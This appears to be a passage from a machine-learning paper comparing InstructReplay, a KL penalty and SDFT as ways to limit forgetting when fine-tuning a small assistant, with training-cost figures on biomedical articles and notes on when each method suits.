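InstructReplay suits a developer who starts from a small assistant and can collect varied instructions. The saved responses don't depend on the new task, so the developer can reuse one set for many fine-tuning runs. On the biomedical articles, InstructReplay took 1.6 to 2.2 GPU-hours of training per model, not counting the time to generate the responses. A KL penalty on the task answers took 1.3 to 1.9 GPU-hours, and SDFT took 3.6 to 9.1. Training on the saved tokens with the SFT loss would avoid the forward pass through the base model but cause slightly more forgetting.

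SDFT needs no general prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that it takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time, because the student has to generate outputs during training. It is most attractive when the base model has at least seven billion parameters and the demonstrations differ greatly from the model's own style. SDFT and InstructReplay could also be combined, since SDFT acts on the task prompts and InstructReplay on everything else, but Shi and colleagues tested them only as alternatives.
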